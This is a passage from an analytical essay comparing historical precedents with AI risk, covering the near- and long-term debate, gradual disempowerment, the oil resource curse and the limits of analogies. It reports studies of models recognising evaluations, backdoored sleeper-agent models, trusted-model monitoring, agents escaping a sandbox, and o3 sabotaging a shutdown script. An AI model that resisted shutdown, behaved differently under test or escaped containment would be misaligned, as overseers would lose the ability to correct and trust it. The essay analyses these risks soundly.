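The errors about AI progress could still matter to these estimates. If a forecaster gave a low estimate partly because superhuman AI seemed unlikely this century, faster progress is a reason to raise it. If the forecaster already expected such AI but thought people would control it, a high score on FrontierMath is a much weaker reason to change the estimate. Tournaments could separate these beliefs by asking for the chance that superhuman AI arrives by a certain date, and then for the chance of catastrophe if it does. They could also ask about smaller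 failures, such as another escape from a test environment, so that people could score the forecasts within a year.

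## Which lessons hold both for AI in use today and for far more capable AI?

Many researchers prefer to study harms that AI already causes, partly because nobody can check the accuracy of a forecast of human extinction. Others think permanent catastrophe should take priority because it would be so much worse. The two groups have argued for years, but many of the same historical cases are relevant to both concerns.

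### The dispute between the two camps

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the two factions "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists worked on problems such as biased algorithms and lost privacy, and some considered talk of superintelligence a distraction. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Some futurists replied that their problem was far bigger than any present one.

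In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see the two kinds of concern as disconnected. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) questioned the labels themselves in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects fall, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and they don't always go together. For example, an algorithm already in use could make a society more unequal for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such long-lasting effects of current systems because neither the near-term nor the long-term camp saw them as its concern.

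The labels also led people to misunderstand what they disagreed about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it would come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was already important and feasible.

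The two camps can still support the same policy for different reasons, which lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement. *Bridging the gap* proposes using such agreements in AI policy. For instance, both camps could back independent audits, one to find biased hiring tools and the other to find models that behave well only during tests.

### Is AI safety a branch of ordinary safety engineering?

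In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published research on AI safety. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of academic papers for work that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers to find work the search had missed. From the 2,783 papers this produced, they removed those that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

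Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred image that a system can misread. Other groups covered poor monitoring, deliberate attacks, and agents that do something dangerous while learning. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included a few papers on extinction. They concluded that AI safety extends the work engineers already do in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They worried that equating AI safety with existential risk (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) would put off people who doubt that risk but could help make AI safer. They added that existential risk still deserves study.

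The review's method partly produced this result. A search for "robust" finds many papers on statistical reliability, and the review left out LessWrong and most unpublished papers, where much of the work on existential risk appears. The 383 papers therefore show that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but they can't be used to estimate its share of the whole field. A better argument for common roots is that some technical problems matter at every level of capability, such as corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it.

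*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that people worried about existential risk ignore the lessons of safety science. It rejects questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself, as well as questions about risk from hypothetical inventions. It holds that it is a mistake to study a machine apart from the people who build and use it.

This is a fair objection to stories about a superintelligence that leave out its developers, customers and regulators, but it doesn't justify ignoring future systems. Engineers analyse a reactor's hazards before anyone builds it, and safety science distinguishes hazards from accidents so that people can act before an accident happens. Kasirzadeh has applied the same methods to existential risk. Safety science is limited there, however, because its lessons come mostly from disasters that left plenty of people alive to investigate them.

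### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Presentists often say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, measuring participants' concerns after showing them different accounts of AI's risks. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, participants remained highly concerned about present problems even after reading dramatic warnings, and they consistently ranked threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses above extinction.

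*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took this as support for a general rule of doubting claims that one worry crowds out another. The experiments don't support a rule that broad, because they measured what individuals thought after reading something, not how newspapers divide limited space or legislatures divide limited time. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that attention to long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

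Warnings about extinction may also fail to move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more after messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. This somewhat supports Loke's advice to link long-term risks with nearer ones, but a message that raises concern about jobs won't necessarily build support for limits on superintelligence.

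### A test for whether a lesson transfers

A lesson from the past may stop working if it relies on something that more capable AI would take away. We can check whether the lesson needs people to notice a failure, to be able to correct it, or to survive the first one as a society. When the Therac-25 killed patients, for example, other hospitals could still learn from the accidents.

| Lesson and an example | Must people notice? | Must they be able to correct it? | Must they survive the first failure? | As AI becomes more capable |
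|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust proxies (melamine in milk) | No | No | No | Holds, and matters more |
| Limit delegated power (the Praetorian Guard) | No | No | No | Holds if the limits come first and can't be bypassed |
| Use independent overseers (Gujarat's auditors) | Yes | Yes | No | Weakens if overseers can't follow the work |
| Keep the ability to switch off (Knight Capital) | Yes | Yes | No | Weakens if people notice too late or depend on the system |
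| Report incidents (the Hugging Face attack) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakens if small failures no longer precede large ones |
| Learn by trial and error (the *Thresher* and SUBSAFE) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails if the first large failure is permanent |

The lesson that holds best for both current and far more capable AI is to distrust proxies, because people can apply it before anyone has found a particular fault. A milk buyer who had never heard of melamine could still have refused to rely on a single nitrogen test for protein. This caution matters more as AI becomes more capable, since a better optimiser is more likely to find bad answers that score well. But people who know that a measure is unreliable still have to find a better one.

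Limits on power can also prevent harm before anyone detects a threat. An emperor who never lets one commander control the whole palace guard doesn't have to discover that commander's plot. An AI agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, whatever its training has taught it to pursue. But limits only help if they hold, and OpenAI's sandbox didn't. Competition also gives companies a reason to relax limits on a system that is making them money.

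Oversight depends on how fast people's ability to understand and stop AI systems grows compared with the systems' own capabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the difference as a capability-control gap:

gap = capability of AI systems − people's capacity to control them

Nobody has a common unit for these two quantities, so the comparison is shorthand and can't give a number. It does show that more capable AI needn't defeat oversight if methods of control improve as quickly. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a growing gap may be safe for a while if the safeguards began with a large margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

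The lesson about trial and error depends most on whether people can survive a disaster. Suppose each new AI model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and people learn enough from each disaster to halve that chance. If they can recover, they will probably have at most two disasters in the first 100 models, and the technology will become safer. If they can't recover, they never get to use what they learned, and their chance of getting through 100 models without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%.

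Small failures can partly replace large ones as a source of lessons. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave OpenAI a chance to study a loss of control that it could reverse. Such lessons are less useful if a much more capable model would fail differently. If that model recognised when it was being tested, the small failures might stop even though it was still dangerous.

Leaded petrol and biased hiring tools both do harm that is hard to see, so lessons that rely on people noticing when something goes wrong can fail at any level of AI capability. The test therefore doesn't simply separate present harms from future ones.

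### How small harms could become permanent

Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this "decisive" risk with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

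Her argument uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect each other. A disturbance starts in one part, spreads through its connections and grows as other parts react. If it passes a threshold, the whole system can change suddenly. When one power station fails, for example, others have to take on its load, which may overload them and black out a region.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Citizens resist close government surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might manage any one of these problems, but together they leave it much less able to cope with the next shock.

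If this is right, work on misinformation or surveillance is also work on existential risk, and the two camps have less to argue about. But the scenario only describes how a collapse could happen. It doesn't show that one is likely. The claim that society couldn't recover is the hardest to support. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence of a severe disaster is not evidence of a permanent one, and that each step between them needs its own argument. Steinhardt counted 11 great disasters since 1500, and humanity recovered from all of them, although none involved a technology that most of the world depended on at once.

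### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a permanent loss that might happen without a collapse. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures have historically served people fairly well because they needed people. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do the work of all these people, companies and governments would be under less pressure to serve them.

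Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on wages. A policy that cuts wages by a tenth would cost it £8 billion. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and wage taxes only £10 billion, the same policy would cost £1 billion. The government would then have much less financial reason to avoid the policy, or to pay for good schools.

Soldiers and police officers also restrain governments, because they can refuse orders or let a ruler fall, while automated forces might do neither. An AI system might also predict protests and stop them before they grow.

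Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay wealthy but have less and less say in what happens. In the extreme one, they can't meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen if each company or government hands a little more work to AI because rivals that do so gain an advantage, even if no AI system plans it.

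Institutions might not be able to correct each other either. A government could solve the immediate problem of lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. But people would then rely for their income on a government that no longer depended on them, and they would have to trust it to keep behaving well.

This kind of disempowerment would be hard to notice because the economy could be growing quickly throughout. It would also be hard to correct, because strikes, votes and revolts would become less effective as it went on. Sienicki and Sienicki add the qualification that handing work to AI isn't disempowerment if people can still take it back.

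### Do governments neglect people they don't need?

Oil-producing countries offer a partial test of Kulveit's premise. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy studied "rentier states", which depend on payments from abroad, mainly for oil. He observed that their governments could fund themselves without taxing citizens, which left them freer to buy off some opponents and coerce others. Later scholars summed this up as "no representation without taxation", according to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

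*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. A meta-analysis of 29 studies also found that oil harmed democracy. From 1960 to 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic. The evidence on whether oil undermines existing democracies is mixed.

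Oil-rich countries might also have had authoritarian governments for reasons other than oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to account for those reasons by following the same countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They found no link between authoritarian rule and greater reliance on natural resources, and many of their calculations suggested that resources helped democracy.

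Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s, but after 1980 countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When they counted only countries with oil income of at least $500 a person as producers, the difference was fivefold. Lall later statistically filled in missing data and also found a curse only in the later period.

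Andersen and Ross attributed the change to who received the money. Foreign companies had kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized their oil fields or forced better terms on them. This fits Kulveit's premise, because oil made little difference to politics until it gave governments an income of their own. It also suggests that much depends on who receives the profits from AI. If a few companies keep most of them, a government that lives on taxes from those companies may come to serve the companies instead of its citizens.

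Other scholars think the curse is limited to particular places. Smith and Waldner argue that it is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic after the early 1980s, and the United States and Canada stayed democratic throughout their resource booms. Smith and Waldner attribute the differences to political institutions and to the groups whose support a government relies on. Swenson and Schmoll write in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's recent oil boom hasn't fundamentally transformed the country's politics in the way the theory predicts.

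The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Kulveit's. An income that doesn't depend on citizens seems to help authoritarian rulers stay in power, but it doesn't reliably turn democracies into dictatorships. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, likewise find no consensus that the curse exists but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

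Oil is also an incomplete test because oil states still need people to serve as soldiers, police officers and officials. Kulveit's argument concerns a government that could manage without them. No such government has ever existed, and its effects could be much stronger than those of oil. On the other hand, democracies already spend heavily on retired people whose work they no longer need, but pensioners can vote and younger workers expect to retire one day, so this doesn't show how a state would treat a whole population it could do without.

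### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious resistance. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protests, unions and new laws. Workers have resisted new technology before, as when the English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and when farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would happen in the same way everywhere, because the European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States.

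Jedlička is right that the scenarios underestimate resistance, but his examples also show its limits. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood writers were more successful in 2023, when their strike won limits on studios' use of AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts, and Kulveit expects people to lose this kind of leverage. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, when people may not yet see much reason for it.

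Better measurements could help people act in time. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. Strong institutions may also need to be in place before the wealth arrives. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found apparent evidence of an oil curse when they didn't account for existing democratic institutions. Those institutions may explain much of why citizens in some countries kept control of governments that had grown rich on oil. If the same is true of AI, people would do better to secure their rights over its profits while governments and companies still need their work.

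## Where do the comparisons with the past break down?

A palace guard, an oil state and a space shuttle differ from an AI system in many ways. By Bartha's test, a difference matters only if it breaks the link between the facts of the old case and the conclusion someone draws about AI. A few differences do break that link, some making AI more dangerous than its precedents suggest and others making it safer.

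### A model can recognise a test

An O-ring erodes the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, so engineers who test enough rings in the cold can predict how the next one will behave. Volkswagen's engines behaved differently during tests only because people wrote software to make them do so.

Language models can often recognise a test without such software. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

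Anthropic's system cards from 2025 and 2026 describe models writing during safety tests that the situation looks like a test. When the company's researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, the model behaved worse in some tests. This suggests that its good results had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

When a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in them, a good test record doesn't show that it will behave well in use. This makes AI more dangerous than a nuclear reactor with the same record. The difference in behaviour doesn't show that the model has harmful aims, since it might treat an artificial emergency differently simply because it is obviously artificial. Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real work, because such tests are harder to tell apart from real use.

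### Copies are cheap

In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer spread so fast that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had reached most of the roughly 75,000 machines it would infect. A frontier model can't spread like that, because it is billions of times larger and needs specialised chips. But anyone who has the chips and the model's parameters can run many copies at almost no extra cost.

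Rulers who destroyed a disloyal force, as Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, did not have to fight that same force again, but a developer that deletes a dangerous model may still have to worry about a stolen copy.

Armies rarely attempt coups partly because a plotter can't be sure others will follow. This safeguard is also weaker for AI, because a model can easily be copied. If ten officers each had an independent 10% chance of joining a plot, all ten would join about once in ten billion times. Ten copies of one model in the same situation might all join 10% of the time, without communicating. Real officers influence each other and real copies receive different information, so the true gap is smaller, but copies of one model are still less likely to disagree with each other than officers are.

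An AI developer that corrects a fault in a model can replace every copy it runs within hours. Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months while the company and regulators worked on a fix.

### When the first failure is fatal

The best-known argument that people will get only one chance is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training without knowing what aims the systems will have. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured reproduction yet produced people who invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with strange aims would want resources that people need and would win any conflict over them.

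Developers can test safety methods only on AI systems too weak to take over. The methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough, because nobody can correct them if they fail. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't reach once it has left. The comparison breaks down because NASA could build another lander after losing the Mars Polar Lander, but people couldn't try again after an AI takeover.

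Clara Collier objected in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that this argument depends on a sharp break between the weaker systems and the fatal one, and that the book does little to show there would be one. If capabilities grow gradually, developers can learn from many systems that are nearly as capable as the fatal one. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, replied that even gradual progress must eventually produce a first system that could defeat humanity.

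Harms is right that there would be a first such system, but Collier's point affects how much developers would know about it. The closer the last safe system is to the first dangerous one, the more developers can learn from its behaviour. The main exception is a system that behaves well because it recognises that it can't yet win. Its behaviour could change suddenly after a small gain in capability, so gradual progress would be much less reassuring.

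Nuclear physicists twice had to rely on calculation before a dangerous first trial. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they calculated that the explosion couldn't set the atmosphere on fire, and they were right. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, they predicted a yield of about 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because a form of lithium they had expected to contribute little produced extra fuel. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Toby Ord uses the two cases to warn about staking humanity on such calculations.

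Physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, but AI developers have nothing as good for predicting what aims training will produce. If the first large failure would be permanent, the lack of such a theory makes AI more dangerous than almost any precedent, because societies learned to manage nearly all earlier risks by failing first. This argument is about how bad an error would be and doesn't show how likely one is.

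### Inspecting, retraining and testing

AI developers can do something like looking inside a guard's head, changing his loyalties and testing him in 10,000 imaginary conspiracies, which no emperor could do. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an optimistic case on this basis in *AI is easy to control* (2023), pointing out that developers can read and change every parameter of a model, run any experiment on it, and reset it afterwards. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

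Belrose and Pope's argument also weakens the comparison with contraception. Natural selection could change people's genes but could not correct their aims during their lives, whereas AI training directly adjusts the system that people will use.

Repeated testing gives developers information that no emperor had. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its developer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times under the test conditions. This figure is only useful if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

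Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope's reasoning may hold for language models, which learn largely from human text, but not for future systems that learn in other ways. Being able to read a model's billions of parameters also doesn't mean that researchers understand them. And training corrects only what affects the score, so an unwanted aim can remain if it never lowers the score.

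*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, shows that retraining can fail. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. When they trained the models against examples that provoked it, some learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to detect.

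Inspection worked better. In a follow-up, Anthropic's researchers built a simple detector that used the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when one would misbehave. They warned that it might not work on a fault nobody had planted. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed.

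The Praetorian Guard is therefore a poor guide to how early people could detect disloyalty in an AI. AI is safer than a mercenary in this respect, as long as inspection methods keep working on more capable models. Customers and regulators benefit much less than developers, because they usually have the same limited access as the team that failed.

### Motives without natural selection

Pizarro wanted gold and status before he reached Peru, but an AI may have no such motives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people and other animals seek dominance because their ancestors had to compete. A machine with no such ancestors needn't have the same drive, however intelligent it is.

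*The Basic AI Drives* (Stephen Omohundro, 2008) argues that a system with almost any goal has a use for resources and a reason to stay switched on, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of people seeking power.

An experiment from 2025 supports both sides. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then told the model explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the resistance disappeared. The model seems to have resisted in order to finish its task, as Omohundro would predict, rather than from an animal's will to survive.

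Conquerors and revolutionaries are misleading evidence about what an AI system would want. AI is less dangerous than their example suggests, because a clear instruction stopped an AI system from resisting in one experiment, but wouldn't have stopped Pizarro. However, a system that pursues a long task with unclear instructions could still resist people, even if it doesn't want power.

### Using AI to check AI

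A sultan who wanted to watch the Janissaries needed another army, whose soldiers had ambitions of their own, but an AI developer can monitor a model with a weaker one that it has good reason to trust. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a possible saboteur and had it write code. The less capable GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each piece of code looked, and people had time to check only a few of the most suspicious. This caught much more sabotage than checking the same number at random would have.

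People may not lose control as soon as an agent works faster than they can read, because a trusted model can monitor it for them. But the trusted model may become too weak to understand the agent. If the developer uses a copy of the agent as the monitor instead, both may have the same fault.

### Money

In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argued that people choose historical analogies with consoling endings. For example, the Allies defeated fascism, and the superpowers got through the nuclear arms race. People who compare AI to these events may conclude, without saying so, that it will also turn out all right, and may fail to see how new the situation is.

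The criticism applies better to officials who compare AI to the Manhattan Project than to Miller, because most of his stories ended horribly for somebody. But even his stories have survivors, so a list of precedents can't include anything as bad as the outcome he fears most.

Tooze objects to the Manhattan Project comparison mainly on financial grounds. In a *Financial Times* column that *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, he described the bomb as a model of government-run science, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising and now depends on Wall Street. He also repeated a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

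The figures support him. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that the United States will invest about $10.3 trillion in AI data centres and their equipment from 2025 to 2032. The table compares this with earlier booms, using historical figures from a previous draft by Van Nieuwerburgh.

| Investment boom | Years | Average share of US GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
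| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

Five big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) were on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash their businesses generate. Outside investors and lenders make up the difference. Meta, for example, sold 80% of its $30 billion Hyperion data centre project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Meta promised to cover part of any loss in the building's value if Meta leaves early, but Van Nieuwerburgh notes that this promise doesn't appear on Meta's balance sheet.

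A government that halted frontier training would hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Tooze's *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026), warned that an abrupt slowdown could send shock waves through the American economy. Private spending on building data centres was about $9 billion higher in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while spending on other private construction fell by about $46 billion. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, and *The Superintelligence Racket*, in In These Times, reported that the sale was billed as the biggest stock market debut ever.

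The AI industry as a whole can become entrenched before any single AI system does, so the fact that governments could have stopped the bomb does not show that they could stop AI as easily. In this respect, AI is more dangerous than the bomb was.

But commercial history has closer precedents. American railways also relied on private investors and heavy borrowing. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after financing the Northern Pacific Railway, and the panic that followed closed the New York Stock Exchange for ten days. Railways kept spreading anyway. EconoFact likewise points out that earlier technologies went through busts even when they became essential.

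Railways are a less reassuring precedent for safety. Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873, but for years most American railways kept using a design that made workers step between moving cars. Coupling accidents killed hundreds of workers a year. Companies didn't want to pay for the change, and the new couplers were of limited use until other companies' cars had compatible ones. Congress made automatic couplers compulsory in 1893.

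The East India Company shows how a government can acquire a stake in a company it should be controlling. From 1767 the Company paid the British government £400,000 a year, so ministers had a reason to protect its income. When the Company ran out of money in 1772, however, Parliament could set conditions for rescuing it.

AI companies' dependence on investors could make AI safer in one respect, because investors can stop funding them without waiting for a law or a treaty. A financial crash would slow the construction of data centres, and a government that bailed out AI companies could demand safety rules in return. The crash would also leave less usable infrastructure behind than the collapse of a railway boom did, since track lasts for decades and AI chips quickly become obsolete. But a company short of cash has a stronger reason to release a model early, and investors won't necessarily withdraw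 when the technology is most dangerous.

### The cases that went well

Miller's list leaves out hired guards who died for their employer. When an imperial army sacked Rome in 1527, 147 of the Pope's 189 Swiss Guards died defending him, and the Guard still protects the Pope today. The list also includes July 1914 but not the Agadir crisis of 1911, when France and Germany came close to war over Morocco and then negotiated.

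The most useful example Miller leaves out is civil aviation's success in preventing accidents. Miller includes the crash of Air France Flight 447, but such disasters have become rare, even though the industry is complex, competitive and unforgiving of error. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. One reason is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI because the board is independent of both the industry and the Federal Aviation Administration, and publishes its findings in full.

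Successes are most informative when researchers count them alongside failures. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Christopher Costello and colleagues examined more than 11,000 fisheries. In 121 of them, each boat or company owned a tradable share of the permitted catch, so it had less to gain from racing its rivals. By 2003, these fisheries were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others. Competition can therefore lead to a collapse like that of the North Atlantic cod, but it does not make one inevitable.

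The way examples are selected can also make the past look safer than it was. Volkswagen is on Miller's list because researchers caught its fraud, but nobody can list frauds that were never discovered. As the likelihood ratio for hand-picked examples already suggested, a list of failures is a poor way to estimate the odds, because it can make them look too high or too low.

### Grading Miller's thirteen

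The cases are still useful for identifying mechanisms, though some match AI much better than others. In the table, a strong match has a well-understood cause that people have also observed in AI systems or the companies that build them. A partial match shares some of the cause but has an important gap or difference. A weak match resembles the feared outcome without giving much reason to expect it. The grades apply to the precedents, not the dangers.

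| Precedent and feared failure | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Melamine (reward hacking) | Strong | Paying for a proxy produced the fraud, and experiments show training on a proxy doing the same |
| Knight Capital (speed) | Strong | Both cases involve software that acts faster than staff can diagnose a fault |
| Leaded petrol (externalities) | Strong | OpenAI's agents damaged another company, though in an extinction developers would die too |
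| Pizarro (takeover) | Partial | A small advantage can grow through alliances, but the Incas didn't build or test the Spaniards |
| Praetorian Guard (hired power) | Partial | Access gives an agent power over its employer, but developers can inspect and retrain a model |
| Cod (races) | Partial | Restraint costs each competitor, but a few large companies are easier to regulate than many fleets |
| Volkswagen (deception) | Partial | Models can recognise tests, but engineers designed Volkswagen's deception |
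| Border Gateway Protocol (entrenchment) | Partial | Dependence would protect any system, but no AI model is yet as hard to replace |
| July 1914 (collective decisions) | Partial | Fear of falling behind drives both, but AI developers have years to negotiate instead of weeks |
| Bolsheviks (power-seeking) | Weak | The party set out to take state power, so it doesn't show that other goals lead there |
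| Ant fungus (rewriting values) | Weak | The fungus evolved to control one kind of host over a very long time |
| Congo Free State (suffering) | Weak | The regime needed forced labour, which a very capable AI might have no use for |
| Franciscans (value drift) | Weak | New friars and donors changed the order, while a model's parameters stay fixed unless someone retrains it |

A weak historical precedent doesn't necessarily make an argument weak. Omohundro's reasoning about power, for example, doesn't depend on the comparison with the Bolsheviks, and the shutdown experiments are better evidence for it than the Russian Revolution is.

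Some of these grades could change. The Volkswagen case would become a strong match if researchers found a model that behaved well in tests and badly in use because ordinary training had rewarded it for passing, without anyone planting the behaviour. The Border Gateway Protocol would also become a strong match if a hospital or bank found a serious fault in an AI agent and kept it running because the staff could no longer do the work themselves.
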